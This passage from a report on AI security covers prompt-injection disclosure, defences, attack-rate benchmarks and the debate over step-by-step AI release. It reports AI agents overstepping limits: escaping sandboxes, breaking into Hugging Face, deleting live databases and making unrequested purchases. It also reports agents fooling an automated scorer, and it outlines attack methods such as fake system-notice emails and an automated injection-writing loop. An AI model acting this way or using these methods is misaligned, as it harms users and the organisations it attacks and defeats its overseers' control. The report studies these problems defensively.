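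Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into 46 that state which AI problems they accept, 115 that have a reporting channel but don't mention AI, and 103 that reject AI reports or have no channel. They suggest that many AI companies are young and put growth ahead of security procedures. They find that vendors generally clarified their policies only after researchers published on the problems and real incidents occurred.

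Even when a company has a channel for reports, how it classifies a report can decide what happens to it. OpenAI classified Rehberger's first report on false memories in ChatGPT as a safety issue and closed it. The company made a repair only after he stole conversations in an attack that depended on a false memory.

Researchers sent out a much larger set of reports after attacking email agents, which read and manage a user's mailbox. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) first tried ordinary injections, which worked in only 5–8% of trials. They then wrote emails that imitated technical notices from the mail system, so that deleting or forwarding messages looked like a necessary repair. These emails succeeded in 353 of 480 controlled trials (about 74%) and worked on all 63 real applications they tested, usually within two attempts.

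Wu and colleagues notified 67 vendors. Only 22 formally acknowledged the risk, including the makers of all four major software frameworks for building such agents. The reports led to 16 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws. The team's prototype blocked the attack by checking whether the mail system was in the state that the email claimed. None of the existing applications did this check, so they were still exposed when the paper appeared.

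Low response rates also occur outside AI. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers of ordinary software fixed only 5–26% of flaws reported in bulk, compared with 58–94% in programmes that sent a smaller, curated set. The programmes differ in other ways, so bulk reporting may not be the cause. Acknowledging a report is easier than fixing a flaw, so the email vendors' one-third acknowledgement rate is worse than it looks beside these fix rates.

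### Noticing one's own agents

When a developer's own agents cause damage, there may be no outside report to act on, so the important measure is how long the developer takes to notice what the agents did.

One of the summer incidents at US government sites involved Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The access took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

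OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face nine days after the first theft of internal files on 11 July, and 55 days after the agents first escaped to the internet in May. Hugging Face had shut the agents out within two days of that first theft.

It is harder to tell how quickly Anthropic noticed its models' three breaches. The company disclosed them at least three months after the first of the tests involved, but it may have discovered them well before announcing them, so the disclosure date gives only an upper limit.

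These delays are not directly comparable to the repair times above, because a product flaw may harm nobody while the vendor fixes it, whereas these agents had already entered other organisations' systems. Disclosure policies also do little to help a victim that doesn't know whose agents attacked it, as Hugging Face didn't.

### What stays private

No developer appears as a finder in the first table because a developer's own discovery seldom leads to a public demonstration. After attacks by its own testers, OpenAI updated Operator's monitor in one day, faster than any dated repair above. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, has presumably found many more flaws that outsiders have not seen. If companies often fix such problems before launch, they are faster and more careful than the public record suggests. But the record also omits any internal warnings they ignored.

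A private report can change who seems to have found a flaw first. The security company Preamble privately disclosed prompt injection in GPT-3 on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). That was four months before Goodside's tweets made the attack famous, but Preamble published its account only on 22 September. Criminals have even less reason to publish the flaws they find, so somebody may have known about a flaw before the date of its first demonstration.

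The record also reflects the interests of a few people. Ten of the 12 repair times come from Rehberger, who looks mainly for data theft in well-known products and keeps careful timelines. A flaw in a little-used product could last for years without entering these tables. People who find flaws also choose when to publish. Aim waited until Microsoft had fully repaired Copilot, while Chaikin and Sahib published the Comet screenshot flaw after 20 days but held back another in the Opera Neon browser at the vendor's request.

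## Why is prompt injection still open, and how far have attack rates fallen?

Prompt injection remains unsolved because nobody has found a way to make a language model reliably separate its user's instructions from instructions in the text it is working on. Developers' fixes have made attacks fail more often but have not ended them. In one test in July 2026, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

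### No slot for data

SQL injection, the database attack that gave prompt injection its name, has a complete remedy called the parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with an empty slot for the visitor's input, and the database never runs the text in that slot, however it is worded. If a visitor types a command to delete the customer table, the database searches for a customer with that name.

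A language model has no separate slot for data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Labels that mark some of the text as data are also text, and training a model to heed them makes it less likely to obey a planted instruction but doesn't rule it out. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated as SQL injection can be. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its privileges, by adding a check, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage an injection can do.

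He also worries about timing. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases, and safer defaults came only after a decade of leaks. Developers are now putting language models into most applications, although prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, has no complete fix.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which compares prompt injection to online scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, goes further and calls prevention impossible in the general case, though he thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. A reader commented that a different architecture that did not put everything into one undifferentiated stream of tokens might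 avoid the problem. That possibility remains open, since David C's argument is also about current models.

Even a perfect boundary would not settle every case, because agents often have to act on what they read, as Claude did with the setup instructions in Martin's PDF.

### Training against attacks

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions. Anthropic shows Claude simulated web pages that contain injections and rewards it for spotting and refusing them, even when the injected text looks official or urgent.

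The training can only be as good as its supply of attacks, so OpenAI built a model to find new ones for Atlas's browser agent. The process works like this:

1. The attacking model writes a possible injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the cycle several times before submitting a final version.
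4. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to successful attacks.
5. OpenAI trains the browser agent on the attacks that still work against it.

In one attack that this process found, an email in the user's inbox contained hidden instructions to write to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI says the attacking model could direct an agent through tens or hundreds of steps and found strategies that had not come up in human red teaming or outside reports. In December 2025 the company gave all Atlas users a version of the agent trained on the new attacks.

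OpenAI's attacking model can read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. This gives OpenAI an advantage in finding attacks but doesn't guarantee that it will find every one first. Anthropic still finds that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at discovering creative attacks. Zenity demonstrated attacks on Atlas at Black Hat eight months after OpenAI described its method.

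Defences also tend to look stronger against old attacks than against new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested published defences with attacks that adapted to them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that such attacks easily bypass defences that had reported a 0% attack success rate. A defence that Pulipaka and colleagues tried on Kimi K2.6's memory largely failed in the same way. Anthropic warns in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that a fixed set of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

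### Filters and confirmations

A developer can also put a separate classifier in front of the model to scan web pages, emails and other tool results for injections. When Anthropic tested its browser extension with Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone. The original safeguards lowered that only to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. The improved safeguards also cut the rate for the older Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.8% to 2.0%, so they made more difference than the choice of model. VentureBeat reports a similar gain for Meta's filters, which cut successful attacks on a public test of 97 tasks from 17.6% to 1.75%.

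Lists of suspicious phrases are a weak form of this defence because, as David C notes, an attacker can rephrase a command in infinitely many ways. He advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. Marking outside text as data, which Microsoft has tested, makes attacks harder but not impossible. Stricter filters also raise more false alarms, as OpenAI's monitor for Operator did on harmless screens.

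Confirmations catch an attack only if the product asks about the harmful action and the user recognises it. In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues tested, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted instruction makes it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Few products would ask permission to mark an email as read, and the user would see a normal summary. OpenAI recommends narrow requests for this reason. An assistant told to review the inbox and take whatever action is needed is much easier for a hostile email to misdirect.

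### Limiting what text can trigger

The remaining approach assumes that some injections will succeed and limits what they can do. David C considers this the most important part of a secure design. He recommends enforcing these limits with ordinary software rules, because a rule that blocks an action works no matter how persuasive the hostile text is.

He quotes a simple version from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, so it could not open company documents. This rule would have stopped EchoLeak. It would also have stopped Microsoft 365 Copilot from combining an outside email with internal files in one answer, and that ability is much of the reason companies buy it.

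CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, keeps more of the system's usefulness. It plans its steps from the user's request alone, before reading any outside text, so that text can supply values for a step but cannot add one. If a user asks it to send a colleague a summary of a conference page, a hostile line on the page could distort the summary but could not add another recipient.

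This works best when the request determines the steps in advance. But a coding agent may need to read a bug report to find out what to do next, so its steps depend on outside text. In 2023, Positive Security raised the same objection to Willison's proposal of a second model without tools for Auto-GPT.

Logs can also help, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, and a run of failed tool calls may reveal one in progress. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

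### The public competition

The security company Gray Swan held a three-week public competition, with $40,000 in prizes, to see how well current models resisted skilled attackers. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, report on 41 scenarios in which an agent used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants saw the conversation so far, knew which harmful action to cause, and could write text in one place that the agent would read. A successful attack had to cause the action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

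The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

Successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate for each model, so participants did not seem to be running out of working attacks, but a few skilled participants probably had a large influence on the totals. Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because a real attacker rarely sees the conversation or knows the names of the agent's tools. The competition did not cover attackers who adapt over several turns, and it ran ten of the models with extended reasoning switched off.

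### Repeated attempts

A success rate for one attempt is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on another Gray Swan test, strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100.

If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would have a 38% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.953^10) and a more than 99% chance in 100. The reported figures are lower, especially for 100 attempts, so the attempts did not all have the same, independent chance of success.

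A likely reason is that some cases are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that 37% of cases resisted every attempt and that each attempt on the rest had a 7.5% chance of success. The average success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, which is almost exactly the reported pattern. Other mixtures could give similar figures, but in any of them a company can't tell from the average whether its own agent is in a resistant case or in one where a persistent attacker will nearly always succeed.

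### Which figures are comparable

Attack rates from different tests can't form a trend because the tests differ in their attacks, tasks and definitions of success. For Opus 4.5 alone, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time on the test above, 8.0% in Anthropic's browser test and 0.5% in the public competition.

Anthropic has since retired the test behind the 4.7% figure, Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, because Claude models had been scoring near the maximum for several releases. Its replacement has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a Gray Swan competition, chosen because they worked on many models. The Opus 5 card reports these results, and the last column shows what 15 independent attempts would have given:

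| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | about 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | about 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | about 38% |

Opus 5 was about ten times as resistant as Sol, and the comparison is reasonably fair because the models faced the same attacks. Anthropic ran the test, using Claude without added safeguards and rival models through their public services, which may have had some. However, the attacks came from the first quarter of 2026, before Opus 5 was released, and nobody had written them to defeat it.

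Anthropic's newer browser test has 129 scenarios containing attacks by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts at each. It also compares Claude with and without "auto mode", which combines a scan of incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. These are the results with extended thinking switched on:

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
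|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on Opus 5's 0% attack rate, though the article makes clear that this figure depends on auto mode. Opus 4.8's 0.08% was one successful attempt in 1,290, so the test can't distinguish the two models once auto mode is on. Against the models alone, the rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5, which is a large and real improvement. Safeguards also improved between the two system cards. In May, according to VentureBeat, Opus 4.8's rate on this test was 0.5% with Anthropic's protections.

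Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2% of similar scenarios, by the usual 95% statistical bound. Opus 5 was less secure in other settings. With 200 attempts per scenario and Anthropic's scans switched on, the attacker still broke 4 of 40 coding scenarios and 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios. Anthropic had not yet set up the live bug bounty in which outsiders attack the newest model directly. VentureBeat points out that customers who build their own products on the model don't automatically get the safeguards. The figures without safeguards may therefore be closer to those customers' risk.

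Newer models have not always been more resistant. On what appears to be the same browser test, the attack success rate was 5.9% for Mythos Preview and 29.7% for the later Mythos 5. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's score for resisting known attacks through connected services fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate after 15 attempts was 20.0%, about the same as GPT-5.5's 20.8%. Google published no comparable rate for Gemini 3.

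Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test the company reports. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant overall, but the card's summary warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model released soon afterwards, largely matched Anthropic's larger models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 was weaker than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan test, mostly when it worked from a screen. Anthropic's July comparison doesn't include OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.

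A public challenge gave a more encouraging result for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his OpenClaw assistant, which ran on that model, and try to make it reveal its secrets. The assistant had instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) thinks the result fits the progress he has seen in training. He still advises against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. Opus 4.6 had been much easier to attack in Anthropic's computer-use test.

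### Planted instructions on the real web

Laboratory tests measure how often an attack works once an agent encounters it. To find out how often agents might encounter one, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of these attacks, such as orders to ignore previous instructions (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). They checked the matches by hand to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

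Researchers confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. Searches of two other databases of internet-connected machines brought the total to about 15,400 instructions on 11,700 pages. Around 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata.

Most of the instructions did not come from attackers in the usual sense. In the Common Crawl sample, the sites' own operators had placed 81% of them, and another 18% were in material that others had supplied, such as job postings. Comments and other user posts, the route Brave used against Comet, accounted for 220 instructions on 127 pages. Across all the sources, about 4,000 instructions were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to detect automated visitors, and 1,500 to manipulate what a model said about someone or something. The most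 common template told the model to return random numbers.

Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages with planted instructions. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models when the page was plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% when it kept its markup, which gives clues about where each piece of text belongs. The trials measured compliance during a summary, so they don't show how often an agent with access to accounts would take a harmful action.

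The count probably misses the more skilful attacks. The search relied on known phrases, none of which appear in a plain request to download a "support tool", like the one that got Claude to infect Rehberger's test machine. Common Crawl also doesn't include private inboxes, calendars or shared documents, where Aim Security and Zenity planted their instructions.

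## Do these failures support or undercut releasing AI step by step?

Developers brought attack rates down only after they had connected models to inboxes, browsers and command lines. Supporters of iterative deployment can argue that the policy worked, since real use exposed a problem and developers then reduced it. Critics can answer that developers kept widening access to systems they knew were insecure. The dispute matters beyond email assistants because OpenAI presents iterative deployment as a way to reach far more powerful AI safely.

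### OpenAI's argument

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for releasing weaker systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wanted to avoid "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, it said, which made it hard to plan everything in advance. It also expected a gradual transition to give the public and lawmakers time to decide what they wanted while the stakes were fairly low.

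In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers could only prepare by practicing on weak systems, treating them with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI did this in 2019 when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. By 2025 it expected a series of steadily more useful systems instead, and concluded that the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one.

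For this to work, four things have to be true:

1. Failures show up while they are still small.
2. Developers notice them.
3. Developers fix them before widening access.
4. The lessons carry over to stronger systems.

OpenAI doesn't claim that step-by-step release will suit every future system. In 2023 it wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance shifted between the benefits of deployment and harms such as helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race. Its 2025 post mentions giving risky models only to trusted users, or testing them in secure settings. Neither text explains how the company would recognise when step-by-step release was no longer suitable. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them".

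### How the premises fare

Most of the early failures were small. Bing Chat threatened a student but could do nothing to him, and the eggs that Operator bought without asking cost $31.43. Staged release may have had little to do with this. In April 2025 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, cited the models' own limitations as the reason the company was confident they had been safe to deploy in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI expected that reason to stop applying soon, and fifteen months later its agents broke into Hugging Face.

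Even that break-in followed smaller incidents. The agents had reached the internet in May and scanned OpenAI's research network in June, so anyone who understood those events had weeks to act. To that extent, the record supports OpenAI's case for step-by-step release. But the time available depends on how quickly the agents' access and ability grow, and a small failure can become large before anyone responds.

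Someone usually noticed the failures, but in the public record the developer was seldom first. OpenAI can reasonably count outsiders as part of the system, since its 2025 post recommends drawing on the insight of everyone involved. But their reports still had to reach someone who would act. Microsoft missed the complaint from India about its rude chatbot, and OpenAI told Rehberger that the image leak was a feature. Willison describes a similar case in which researchers sent Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, a clear explanation and a video of data leaving its product. Writer replied that it did not consider this a security issue. Willison thinks people often struggle to understand prompt injection even after a clear explanation.

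OpenAI's long-horizon model is its best example of noticing a failure itself. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that limited use by its own staff had revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. Customers never had access to the model. But in the same period, OpenAI's cyber test agents were getting onto the internet, and the runs continued. Staff probably paid closer attention to the long-horizon model because they were working with it themselves, while the test agents ran in the thousands.

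Developers did worst at fixing failures before widening access. After the package server failed in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and within days agents had escaped again. OpenAI changed its practice much more after the Hugging Face break-in, when it moved its most advanced training offline, had its own models attack its defences and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Supporters of step-by-step release can fairly say that the company learned, but the policy is supposed to prompt such changes after a small failure, and here they came only after a serious one.

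Some lessons carried over to later systems. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse harmful requests in a browser, whereas a GPT-4o agent in an earlier experiment had attempted most of them. But the transfer was not automatic, since GPT-4o's training to refuse in chat had not extended to browsing by itself. Lessons also tend to stay inside one company. Replit separated practice databases from live ones after its agent wiped Jason Lemkin's data in July 2025. Nine months later, an agent in another product, using another hosting company, deleted PocketOS's live database. In its 2025 post, OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

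### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers can learn a great deal from weak systems. His concern is AI powerful enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. At that point, a sufficiently bad mistake leaves nobody alive to learn from it. Developers would have to make alignment work in safe conditions and then rely on it in dangerous ones, where they could not have tested it.

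He expects this transfer to be hard. Some problems may not appear in weaker systems, or may return after a first patch. For example, an AI might behave well in order to look aligned to its programmers. Researchers could try to provoke such problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee the right ones and produce them in a realistic form. One careful company stopping at a safe level would not solve the problem either, since he expects others to build the dangerous system soon afterwards.

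Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they compare the problem to choosing a colleague called Bob as dictator of a country. You could first make him pretend dictator of a town and watch for abuses, but the townspeople could still overpower him or deny him the job, so his good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do with an army. They also discuss tricking a weak AI into believing that it has real power, but argue that an AI researchers can fool is a different system from one they can't.

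Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers are learning much from the failures they do see. *Will there be warning shots?* describes how NASA investigated the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. Engineers traced it to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaky cooling line, and could change the design. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers instead retrain a model until the bad behaviour is rare and never find out what went wrong inside it.

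Bing Chat fits this description, because Microsoft capped its conversations and outsiders still don't know how much its training contributed to the threats. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares give another example, in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to order its chatbot Grok not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said on controversial topics. Microsoft had a related problem in 2023, when Bing Chat searched for news about itself, and made it decline to discuss the subject. Both companies restricted the behaviour without showing that they had removed its cause.

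OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face agents went further and found specific training tasks that had rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, a cause that a developer can act on. It was still much cruder than NASA's account of the fire, because OpenAI could not identify the part of the model responsible.

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by an author at MIRI, objects to the reasoning behind OpenAI's policy, which treats uncertainty as a reason to proceed and learn. It argues that a real chance of human extinction is a reason to wait, and that scientists can reason from the evidence they already have without running an experiment that might kill everyone. It also notes that OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, which the 2025 post doesn't mention. Fortune reports a related criticism from Miles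 Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and thinks the post subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

### Learning before the critical try

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failure to work on, and they can study deceptive AI in advance. Christiano also sees no need for a drastic jump from weak systems to strong ones, because developers can keep training a model as its abilities grow.

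But Christiano's essay also contains a warning for OpenAI. People usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails, but he expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure would not force them to solve it until too late. This describes well what happened with prompt injection, which Willison named a few months after the essay was written. Microsoft could sell Copilot to businesses while strangers' emails could still mislead it.

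*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a 2025 post by an alignment researcher, defends learning from deployment. The researcher describes a scale that runs from today's systems, where prompt injection can cause a privacy leak, to systems whose failure could kill everyone, with many systems in between. The researcher argues that each generation of models would show which safety methods still worked. If models became inclined to act covertly, the tendency would change gradually between generations, and people would see it long before it was catastrophic. On this view, humanity might still fail, but only by missing many chances.

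Commenters on the post replied that even smooth progress leaves a gap between the last system whose failure people can survive and the first whose failure they can't. One commenter added that a scheming AI has a reason to hide its aims. If AIs learned to do this well before they could take over, researchers would study only the ones that were bad at it.

The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents can't settle this disagreement. The agents wrote openly about fooling an automated scorer and acting outside their instructions, and METR's investigators could read it afterwards. This supports the expectation that misbehaviour will be visible at first, but it could also mean these agents were simply bad at hiding it.

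*Giving AIs safe motivations*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the remaining difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI has to reject catastrophic options that nobody can safely offer it as a test. The essay treats this as the most fundamental part of the problem but also discusses tools for working on it, which puts it between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's positions.

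### Prompt injection against each premise

Critics can cite prompt injection against OpenAI's policy without assuming anything about superintelligence. The failure appeared early, people noticed it immediately, and it did little damage at first. In September 2022 Willison wrote, "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" He knew how to stop SQL injection and several other attacks, and wanted the same confidence before committing to ship any software built on language models.

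Companies went ahead without it. The table pairs six later launches with something their developers could already have known:

| Launch | What people already knew |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins, May 2023 | OpenAI's own testers had found that plugins could carry out prompt injection |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, November 2023 | Greshake and colleagues had predicted that assistants would follow instructions in hostile emails |
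| Claude computer use, October 2024 | Anthropic warned of the danger in its own documentation |
| Operator, January 2025 | Two researchers had hijacked Claude's computer use within days of its launch |
| Comet, July 2025 | Aim Security had published its attack on Copilot a month earlier |
| ChatGPT Atlas, October 2025 | Brave had used a Reddit comment to take over a Comet user's account |

Developers fixed specific leaks between these launches and sometimes delayed a product or left out a feature. OpenAI reportedly delayed Operator because of prompt injection, and it launched ChatGPT agent without memory. But all six launches went ahead without a general solution to prompt injection.

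A defender of step-by-step release can say that waiting for a complete fix to prompt injection would have been unreasonable. If no such fix exists on current architectures, waiting would have kept assistants away from email indefinitely. Companies also sell email services that can't stop every scam. This is a fair defence of the products, provided the possible damage has a limit. But it justifies tolerating the failure, whereas OpenAI's policy promises that developers will correct failures as they go.

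One commenter in the same discussion thread describes the pattern as a loop. A company sees a failure but invests too little in solving it. When the failure begins to hurt the product, the company can't wait for research, so it adds a partial fix. It then builds a more capable system, and the loop repeats. The commenter was describing misalignment, but the account also matches the history of prompt injection.

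Defenders of step-by-step release can point to a large fall in attack rates. But much of that progress came only in 2026, about three years after ChatGPT plugins launched, and people used the more vulnerable models in the meantime.

Supporters of step-by-step release can also point out how little harm anyone has proved. Most of the prompt-injection cases were demonstrations by researchers, and Microsoft found no sign that criminals had used the Copilot flaw. But this record is only partly reassuring, because the victim of a hidden leak may never learn of it. Willison's comparison with the Challenger disaster gives another reason to distrust it. Before that launch, engineers had already seen damage to the seals that later failed, but 24 shuttle flights without the loss of a crew had made the fault seem acceptable.

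Permissions and confirmations also improved. Atlas had a logged-out mode, and Google limited its Chrome agent to sites related to the task. But not every product became more restrictive. OpenClaw ran commands on its users' own computers by default, and Claude for Chrome had permission to work on every site when the University of Washington researchers tested it. Confirmations are also much less useful when users face too many of them.

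The strongest reply is that prompt injection requires an attacker, whose instructions the model mistakenly obeys. A model with bad aims of its own would be a different problem, so failing to solve prompt injection doesn't show that developers will fail to solve that one. It is also unclear which problem is harder, because attackers can keep trying new methods, whereas a model with good aims might never look for a way around its restrictions.

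Critics can answer that the 2026 incidents had no attacker. Nobody had planted instructions for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and Replit's and PocketOS's databases disappeared without any hostile text. Prompt injection is also connected to these cases by how companies behave. It shows what developers do when a known problem is still unsolved and a product is ready to sell, and they could do the same whatever the problem is.

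Commercial pressure is probably part of the reason companies release AI step by step. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* observes that learning from deployment suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. The argument for learning this way may still be correct, but OpenAI's interest in it is a reason to check it more carefully, above all whether the company slows down when the evidence calls for it. The delay to Operator suggests that OpenAI sometimes did. The timing of browser agents suggests the opposite, since Comet and ChatGPT agent launched in the same month and Atlas followed three months later. Launch dates alone can't prove that rivals set the pace, because several companies may have become able to build the same thing at once.

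### Could research have taught the same lessons?

Researchers could have found the general problem without releasing these tools to customers, and largely did. Goodside showed prompt injection on GPT-3 with a few lines of text. Greshake's team used mock email and memory tools to work out attacks that later appeared in real products. Companies could also develop part of the remedy before launch, since OpenAI trained Atlas's agent against attacks that another model wrote and tested in a simulator. The 2024 comparison of GPT-4o in chat and in a browser used 100 written requests, and OpenAI could have run a similar test before anyone put the model in a browser.

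Outsiders can help find flaws before a product goes on sale. The public competition described earlier let hundreds of people attack agents in invented scenarios, so no real mailbox was at risk. It doesn't reproduce everything that Rehberger and others did, because many of the flaws they found were in how finished products display images, store memories or connect to other services.

Real use was better at revealing how people and their accounts would interact with an agent. Summer Yue's assistant followed her instruction for weeks on a small test inbox but lost the instruction when working on her real inbox. Fowler had a payment card saved in his Instacart account, which let Operator spend his money. Crane had left a powerful token in an unrelated file. Atlas could get Amazon's shopping assistant to complete an order that Atlas's own safeguards blocked, which testing Atlas alone would not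 have found. A careful researcher might have imagined any one of these cases, but probably not all of them.

Developers needed only a small number of real users to learn much of this. OpenAI found Operator's everyday mistakes in a trial of 100 tasks, and the long-horizon model's new failures through limited internal use. Microsoft's chatbot had already been hostile in a test in India eleven weeks before the Bing launch. The wider release taught Microsoft little new about the chatbot's tone, but it brought press attention, and Microsoft then acted within days.

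Small trials therefore support a more cautious form of OpenAI's policy, in which a company learns from a limited group of users and widens access once it has dealt with the problems it found. The MIRI author's objection still applies to systems whose first serious failure could be fatal, because a trial with ten users is no safer than general release if the system can escape from it.

### What would change each side's mind

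The researcher who defended learning from deployment predicted that a tendency to act covertly would grow gradually. A severe failure with no milder version in earlier models would count against the argument. So would agents that kept breaking rules but stopped writing about it, so that investigators discovered their actions only from a victim's logs. Another launch like those in the table, with agents gaining wider powers while the previous failure remained unresolved, would be less dramatic evidence against it.

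The defender also complained that evidence from weaker systems seems unable to change Yudkowsky and Soares's view, and asked what would. One commenter, answering for themselves, named two results, either of which would substantially change their expectations, though probably not their overall conclusion. The first was near-zero failure on safety tasks that models can already do, so that they almost never delete whole codebases, lie in their written reasoning or refuse requests improperly. The second was a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards. This partly answers the complaint, since a test of weak systems can lower the estimated odds of disaster without reproducing the conditions that worry Yudkowsky.

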